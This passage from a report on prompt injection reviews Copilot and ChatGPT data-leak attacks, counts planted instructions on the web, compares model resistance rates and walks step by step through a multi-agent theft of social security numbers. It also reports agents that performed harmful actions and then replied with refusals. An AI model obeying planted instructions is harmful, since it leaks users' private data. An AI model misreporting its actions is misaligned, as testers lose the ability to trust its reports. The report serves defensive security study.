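Press reports also disagreed about the severity score. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) attributed the 6.5 to Microsoft and the 7.5 to the US National Vulnerability Database, while The Next Web reported that both official records listed 6.5. TechRadar gave the flaw 10 out of 10 in *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, probably mistaking Microsoft's "critical" rating for a numerical score.

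The lower score fits better because the attack requires the victim to click. Neither score measures how much private data an attacker could have reached. STAR Labs' copy records no known exploitation.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory dated 7 May, covers CVE-2026-26129, another Microsoft 365 Copilot leak from the same spring as SearchLeak. Microsoft gave the SearchLeak record the same title, so customers couldn't tell the two apart by title alone.

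### CoSnitch and ChatMate

Varonis disclosed a third attack, CoSnitch, in August 2026. The researchers worked out how to build it by questioning Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot gave a reason whenever it refused a request, and the researchers used each one to choose their next question.

The United Nations University (UNU) describes what appears to be the same conversation. The researchers asked whether a link could make Copilot run a command without the user pressing anything. Copilot said no and explained which safeguards prevented it. They then asked about variations, and Copilot eventually described an undocumented setting that made this possible.

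The victim had to click the finished link once. Without connected accounts, the link could expose only what the victim had told Copilot. If the victim had connected Copilot to outside accounts, it could also collect email addresses and passwords from Gmail, files from Google Drive and events from a calendar.

CoSnitch also included a way to plant instructions in Copilot's memory through a web page the user asked it to summarise, much as Rehberger had done with ChatGPT in 2024. The instructions survived a change of password, so the usual steps after a break-in would not have removed them.

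Microsoft gave CoSnitch (CVE-2026-24301) a severity score of 8.8, higher than SearchLeak's, although SearchLeak exposed a company's internal files. CoSnitch shows that Copilot had more than one way of running a question from a link. It isn't evidence that someone bypassed the Reprompt patch, because Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft released that patch.

ChatMate (CVE-2026-32193), another attack on Copilot presented that August, included an escape from a sandbox, an environment meant to contain whatever runs inside it.

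### ReLeak

Aim Labs, which discovered EchoLeak, became part of the network security company Cato Networks in September 2025 and is now called Cato AI Labs. Simonovich (2026) announced in *ReLeak* on 3 December that the team had found three new ways to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. Like EchoLeak, all three were zero-click attacks that began with an email.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team used AI agents to write and test malicious prompts. The attack worked if Copilot processed the attacker's email while handling one of the victim's ordinary requests, even if the victim never opened the email, clicked a link or approved an action. Copilot could then search everything the victim had permission to read, including email, documents and financial information.

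Microsoft's injection classifier did not stop the email. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Copilot did not follow blunt commands but could be misled by instructions that looked like legitimate requests. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, describes one such instruction that was disguised as a business requirement. EchoLeak had got past Microsoft's classifier with similarly ordinary wording about 18 months earlier.

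#### Three ways out

In CVE-2026-124115, Copilot put confidential information into the web address of a Markdown image in its answer. The browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. Fadilpašić names Teams as the relay, but Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico name Bing.

**A link inside a saved file (CVE-2026-124132).** Copilot created a document containing a web address with the confidential information attached, and the file went into OneDrive or SharePoint. Microsoft's servers opened the address while processing the file in the background. The researchers made this work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The leak could happen after the conversation had ended and without anyone opening the file.

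**Code run by Copilot (CVE-2026-78501).** Copilot can write Python programs and run them in a sandbox on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing traffic. The researchers found ways around the block, and a program sent the data straight to an outside server.

As with ShadowLeak, neither a content security policy nor monitoring of the company's own network would have caught the second and third methods.

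Each of the three methods worked on its own, so blocking one would have left an attacker the other two. The researchers thought an attacker could combine them, but they did not demonstrate all three running together.

#### The repairs

Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. Microsoft patched the sandbox on 17 September, the saved files on 11 November and the Bing route on 15 November. The sandbox fix took four to seven weeks and the other two took 12 to 16 weeks, depending on when Cato reported each flaw.

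Cato knew of no customers affected by the attacks. As of the disclosure in December, only the sandbox flaw had a public record, with a severity score of 8.6. The other two had reserved numbers but no published details.

### Did closing the exits work?

The table follows the attacks from EchoLeak onwards. The last column runs from the researchers' report to the repair.

| Attack | What the victim did | What it could reach | How the data left | Time to repair |
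|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Asked about a subject the email covered | Anything in the prompt | Picture relayed by Teams | About four months |
| Reprompt | Clicked a link | Personal details and chat history | Copilot's exchanges with the attacker's server | About five months |
| SearchLeak | Clicked a link | Company email, calendar and files | Picture relayed by Bing | Not published |
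| CoSnitch | Clicked a link | Conversations and connected accounts | Copilot sent it to the attacker's server | Under nine months |
| ReLeak, pictures | Made an ordinary request | Anything the employee could open | Picture relayed by Bing | 12 to 16 weeks |
| ReLeak, files | Made an ordinary request | Anything the employee could open | Microsoft's background processing of saved files | 12 to 15 weeks |
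| ReLeak, code | Made an ordinary request | Anything the employee could open | Program in Copilot's sandbox | 4 to 7 weeks |

The attacks came in through links or emails, and in every case Copilot followed instructions written by a stranger. The ways data got out varied more. Each fix presumably stopped the attack it was made for, but data kept leaking through other services that Microsoft ran and trusted.

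Bing is the clearest example of how narrow a repair can be. Zenity demonstrated Copilot leaking data through Bing in August 2024. Varonis did it by another method in 2026, and Microsoft published its record of that flaw on 4 June. Within 11 weeks of that date, Cato reported a further leak through Bing. Infosecurity Magazine doesn't say whether the last two attacks used the same Bing function. If they did, the June repair may have changed only how Copilot displayed its answer. If not, at least two Bing functions could relay data. Either way, data could still leak through Bing after the repair.

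A search engine has to fetch pages and pictures from across the internet, so Bing will always have functions that contact outside servers. Microsoft can fix each function that researchers report, or it can stop Copilot's answers from loading anything from Bing, which would also cover functions that nobody has reported yet.

#### Removing a feature instead

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, chose something closer to the second option after CamoLeak and stopped displaying pictures in Copilot Chat. The same decision in Microsoft 365 Copilot would have stopped SearchLeak and the ReLeak attack through Bing, but not leaks through saved files or the sandbox. To stop those, Microsoft would have had to prevent its servers from opening addresses in files that Copilot wrote, and make sure that programs in the sandbox really had no network access.

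That would still miss ways of leaking data that nobody has thought of, but it differs from repairing each reported attack because the vendor has to list everything that can happen to text after Copilot writes it. For a Word document, that includes processing by servers whose developers may never have considered Copilot.

Copilot's new features add to this list. EchoLeak relied on the displayed answer to get data out, while the ReLeak researchers could also use files and programs.

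#### The same pattern in ChatGPT

Like Microsoft, OpenAI had a new leak in a product it had already patched. In January 2026, a few months after OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak, The Hacker News described a variant called ZombieAgent. It exploited ChatGPT's connections to other apps and required no click. ShadowLeak had attached an employee's name and address to a single web address. ZombieAgent instead gave ChatGPT a list of complete web addresses, which ChatGPT opened in an order that revealed the private text, much as Copilot Chat had done with pictures in CamoLeak.

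ZombieAgent could also persist by planting instructions in ChatGPT's memory. Its methods of getting in, sending data out and persisting all had precedents in attacks researchers had already published.

### Microsoft's layers and Cato's verdict

Microsoft defends Copilot in several ways besides the classifier and the list of approved sites that EchoLeak had got past. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* describes safeguards that stop Copilot from submitting web forms or sending email. Microsoft also converts answers to plain text and isolates the sandbox in which Copilot runs code.

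SearchLeak partly supports this layered approach, since Varonis needed three flaws and the attack would have failed if any one had been missing. The layers also limited what the attacks could do, and none of them simply had Copilot email the files to an outsider.

But several of the layers depended on false assumptions. The plain-text conversion worked only if the browser waited for the finished answer. The list of approved sites worked only if data sent to Bing stayed there, the same mistake that EchoLeak had exposed with Teams. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Cato's conclusion that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

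Cato sells security for AI systems and has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its evidence is strong on the central point. After the repair, the same team sent the same product another email and got private data out in three ways. Microsoft fixed those flaws somewhat faster than it fixed EchoLeak, but a faster repair helps only after somebody has found and reported the flaw.

These cases don't show whether the attacks became harder to carry out, because researchers publish the attempts that worked. Copilot also attracts many attempts because so many companies use it. Cato's use of AI agents makes the cases even harder to compare, since a program can try far more emails than a person can. If ReLeak took many more attempts than EchoLeak, Microsoft's defences improved even though both attacks succeeded.

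## 2026: How often attacks are tried and how often they succeed

A list of disclosed attacks doesn't show how often attacks happen or how often they fail. In April 2026, Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reported on new research by Google and Forcepoint. That headline could mean that people are planting instructions on web pages, that current models obey them, or that somebody has lost data. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

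### Planted instructions on the open web

The largest count so far is in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). It covers about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, or 1.2 billion pages on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

They began with phrases from earlier research and published attacks, such as commands to disregard previous instructions. They swapped in synonyms to build a list of 3,963 phrases, and a program searched every page for them. It found 27,860 matches. More than half were harmless, because tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, often labelling groups of similar ones together, and kept 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

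The researchers also searched Censys and Shodan, two search engines for computers connected to the internet, and found another 3,312 examples of planted instructions. They searched only for pages containing the phrases, so the results can't be used to estimate how common planted instructions are. The table shows what all 15,387 were for, and some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Planted instructions |
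|---|---|
| Make the model produce garbage or break down | 8,894 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 |
| Override the model's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, website or person | 1,521 |
| Get private information out of the model | 13 |

Only 13 of the 15,387 texts, about one in 1,200, were written to extract data. Nine of those targeted the developer's instructions and four targeted secrets. The most common text, which appeared 3,504 times, just told the model to return random numbers.

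Most of the people planting instructions seem to be website owners who dislike having AI systems read their pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 80.6% of the planted instructions, while visitors left only 1.8% in comments and similar places. The instructions also tend to persist, since about two thirds of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one then.

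Khodayari and colleagues call this count a lower bound. They searched for known phrases, mostly in English, so they would miss attacks that use different wording, another language or an image. They report that 99% of the instructions they found openly tried to replace the model's task, but a search for commands to ignore instructions will mostly find that kind. It would probably have missed Aim Labs' email to Copilot, which was written as an ordinary request to an employee.

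A web archive also contains no private mailboxes, calendars or sales databases, where attacks on workplace assistants began. A criminal who wants a company's contracts has little reason to put the instructions on a public page when he can email them to the company. The 13 cases show that data thieves rarely use the open web in this crude way, but they don't show how common attacks by email are.

Google also searched Common Crawl and published its results the same month. It looked for known attack phrases, had Gemini judge whether each suspicious passage belonged to the page around it, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to make assistants recommend a business, and a page that tried to trap AI readers with endless text. A few passages were meant to steal data, and the example Google shows looks like a website author's experiment. Google did not find significant numbers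 of attacks that used methods security researchers published in 2025.

Google found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gives no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or thousands. Two points in time are also weak evidence of a trend.

### Criminals' tools

In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported, based on July research by the email security company Proofpoint, that criminals were developing tools to attack AI agents. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for software that plants instructions in emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

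Researchers had already described most of the techniques. One tool adds a request for financial data to an email in white text on a white background. Another produces a PDF of an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement that also contains an instruction to send out the recipient's spreadsheets. VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many virus scanners, found nothing wrong with the PDF. The calendar tool creates a meeting that appears in the victim's calendar before she accepts it and contains instructions to upload data and then delete the planted text. Proofpoint also saw plans to hide instructions in online advertisements, so that an agent would read them on legitimate web pages.

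An advertisement shows that the seller expects to find buyers, but it doesn't show that the product works. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and doubted whether an agent would read the PDF's hidden text as the seller intended. The company sells protection against malicious email, so it benefits from concern about such techniques, but its assessment was restrained. It suggested that criminals had not changed their methods on a large scale because tricking people still works so well.

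### Do current models obey?

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the planted instructions they had found, each on a different web page. They gave 13 models every page in four forms, from plain text to the complete server response, and asked for a summary each time. Over the 5,200 runs, the models obeyed the instructions 3.9% of the time with plain text and 1.1% or less with the other forms.

Plain text was riskier because it leaves out the page's code, which can show a model that an instruction is invisible to visitors. The lower rates for full code are partly misleading, though, because the code was too long for some models, which gave no usable answer in 20% to 26% of those runs. Models whose weights are not public, such as GPT, followed the planted instruction in five of 800 runs. In six cases across the study, a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

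These were simple texts somebody had left on a web page. AI developers test their models against more skilled attackers and report the results in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic published one for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, and the security expert Bruce Schneier reproduced the figures from its main comparison in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The security company Gray Swan developed the test, which allows an attacker up to 15 attempts.

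| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

With a single attempt, the attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5. The difference between companies is large, and Anthropic chose to publish a comparison in which its models come first.

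OpenAI's tests of indirect attacks make Sol the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models, while Gray Swan's test makes it the strongest. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports OpenAI's figures from an update of 3 August 2026. Instructions planted in emails, web pages, files and tool results worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. When GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find attacks, attacked as the user, it got past Sol about 0.05% of the time. Because the two rankings conflict, a company choosing between the models should test them on its own kind of work.

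Even for one model, success rates vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that rates for Claude Opus 4.8 differed by a factor of ten across the four settings Anthropic tested. When the model was writing code, an attack program that adapted to its responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. In the Gray Swan comparison, 0.5% of single attempts against the same model succeeded.

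The best result is in web browsing, where no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's own browser software in any of 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. This is a real achievement, but 129 scenarios is a small number. Even if they were a random sample of what attackers will try, a test without a failure would be compatible with about 2.3% of all scenarios being breakable. They are not a random sample, because attackers will look for scenarios that nobody thought of testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a warning, added on 9 September, that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning was about OpenAI's alignment tests, but it applies just as well here.

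Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 may not apply to these newer models.

### Many attempts

If attempts are independent, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. Readers can check that assumption against published results for Anthropic's models, which include success rates for both one attempt and several. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and an earlier Gray Swan test, which used particularly strong attacks.

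| Model | Success with one attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if attempts were independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

The measured rate is lower every time, and the gap is largest after 100 attempts, probably because some test cases are much harder than others. Suppose an attack always works on one case in 100 and never on the rest. An attacker who picks a case at random then has a 1% chance of success, whether they try it once or 100 times. If each attempt instead had a 1% chance of success on every case, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 63% of the time. Readers can't distinguish these situations from a report that gives only the rate for one attempt.

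So assuming independence probably overstates how much an attacker gains by repeatedly attacking one target. But a company with thousands of employees remains exposed, since some of them may well be among the easy cases. And a 63% success rate after 100 attempts is still very bad for a model that resisted 95% of single attempts.

### Agents that act

System cards come from the companies that sell the models. Two academic projects tested agents at work and found much higher attack success rates than the system cards report, though the tests aren't comparable.

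Chen and colleagues used their DecodingTrust-Agent Platform to run 3,876 attacks, some by the user and some indirect, in 14 areas of work, from finance to customer service. Agents built with Google's ADK, a toolkit for developers, did worst against indirect attacks, which succeeded 55.7% of the time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was the most resistant but still failed about a quarter of the time.

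These rates are high partly because of how the researchers chose the attacks. A program adjusted each one against a stand-in agent until it worked well, and people then reviewed it, so the collection contains few weak attempts. The models included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the researchers work for Virtue AI, an AI security company.

Many of the indirect attacks also began outside email. The researchers planted instructions in tool descriptions and in "skills", packages of instructions that a user adds to an agent. Both worked more often than instructions in the agent's surroundings, such as messages and documents, but the attacker first has to get the victim to install the tool or skill, while anyone can send an email. Among the simulated services, Gmail, WhatsApp and calendars were more vulnerable than payment or shopping sites.

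The platform's tests also showed that judging agents by their replies can miss successful attacks. Agents built with Google's and OpenAI's toolkits often carried out the harmful action and then replied with a refusal. The platform counts this as a successful attack, but a tester who read only the final message would have counted it as a refusal.

#### Several agents working together

Companies also build systems in which a central agent, the orchestrator, divides a request among specialised agents. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent looked things up in a staff database and another sent emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The software let the database agent open the private table only when the person asking had permission.

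The attacker had no such permission, but could write in the public table. The theft went as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions in a field meant for the name of a department.
2. Someone with permission asks an ordinary question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the field and follows the instructions, which tell it to fetch the social security numbers.
3. The database agent passes the numbers to the orchestrator, with a request to email them.
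4. The orchestrator hands the job to the email agent, which sends them to the attacker.

The access rule worked exactly as intended throughout, since the person whose question started the theft was allowed to see the numbers.

The researchers combined ten planted texts, in two versions each, with five questions and three sizes of database, and ran each combination ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs on each of five models from 2025. A run counted as a theft only if the right numbers went to the right address. When the attacker didn't know how the database was organised, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers in about one in seven to nine runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash in one in 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 in one in 34 to 56. Knowing the layout helped the attacker only a little. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked the numbers once in 3,000 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did.

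Claude Sonnet 4 still leaked data in a version of the system without an email agent. The planted text told the system to copy the numbers into the public table, where the attacker could read them. This worked about once in 78 runs with the smallest database and once in 500 with the largest. The researchers think Sonnet 4 may have learned to treat messages to strange email addresses as suspicious, which wouldn't protect it when no email is sent.

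The success rate also depended on which agent read the planted text. When GPT-4.1 mini ran the database and Claude Sonnet 4 was the orchestrator, thefts succeeded once in six to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had rephrased the attacker's instructions, and Sonnet 4 no longer recognised them as suspicious. A company that uses its strongest model as the orchestrator and cheap ones to read the data may get little of the strong model's protection.

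Naik and colleagues point out that a success rate of one in 500 could expose the data of a 100-person company within five days. This assumes that each person asks one question a day that makes the system read the planted field, which adds up to 500 questions and an average of one theft. If the questions are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 63%.

### Has anyone lost data?

To confirm a theft, an investigator has to show that an assistant read a planted instruction, that private data leaked as a result, and that an outsider received it. Finding the instruction and a vulnerable product isn't enough. The provider's records may show what the assistant read and where it sent data. Evidence that an outsider received the data might be a seized server, stolen documents offered for sale, or the use of a leaked password.

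None of the attacks on products from EchoLeak to ReLeak is a confirmed theft in this sense. Researchers carried them out to demonstrate the flaws, and for several, the finder or the vendor said it knew of no victims. Proofpoint wrote in July 2026 that the vast majority of reports about prompt injection came from research and speculation, not from attacks observed in real use.

There is some evidence that criminals have tried such attacks, but to get an advertisement published rather than to take data. Proofpoint cites a scam page that confirms one attempt, with hidden instructions meant to make an AI system that checks advertisements approve it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the page earlier in 2026.

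Chen and colleagues go further and write that a growing number of real incidents have shown how easily attackers can make agents leak API keys, delete data or make payments. This claim is background to their experiments, and they identify no victim there, so it isn't confirmation either.

### Few attacks, or few that anyone notices?

Attackers may have made few attempts. Google suggests that criminals consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that until recently these attacks were difficult and the hijacked systems unreliable. It expects both to change as AI systems become more capable and criminals use agents to automate their work. But thefts through an assistant are also hard to notice, so there could have been many thefts even though few are known.

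How much a lack of known cases proves depends on the share of thefts that companies would detect. If each theft has an independent chance *d* of coming to light, and none has, we can be 95% confident that the number of thefts is no higher than about

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *d*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If half of all thefts came to light, finding none would mean there had been at most about four. With a 10% chance the limit is about 28, and with a 1% chance it is nearly 300. Nobody has published a reliable figure for *d*, but a company could estimate its own by sending harmless test attacks to its employees' assistants without warning the security team, and counting how many the team reports.

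Email providers could also count the attempts directly. They already scan incoming mail, and could publish how many messages contain instructions for an assistant, including failed attacks. This doesn't require anyone to notice a theft, but like the searches of the web, it would miss messages written like ordinary office requests.

Decoys would catch those too. A company can put a false password or a made-up customer list in a mailbox that an assistant searches, and watch for anyone who tries to use the password or writes to the customers. This works regardless of how the attacker worded the email or how the data got out. The company still wouldn't know whether the thief used the assistant or broke into the mailbox another way, so it would have to compare the result with a similar decoy in a mailbox that no assistant can read.

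If scans found many planted emails but the decoys stayed untouched for a long time, the attacks would probably be failing. If the decoys set off alarms mainly in mailboxes connected to an assistant, unreported thefts would be happening.
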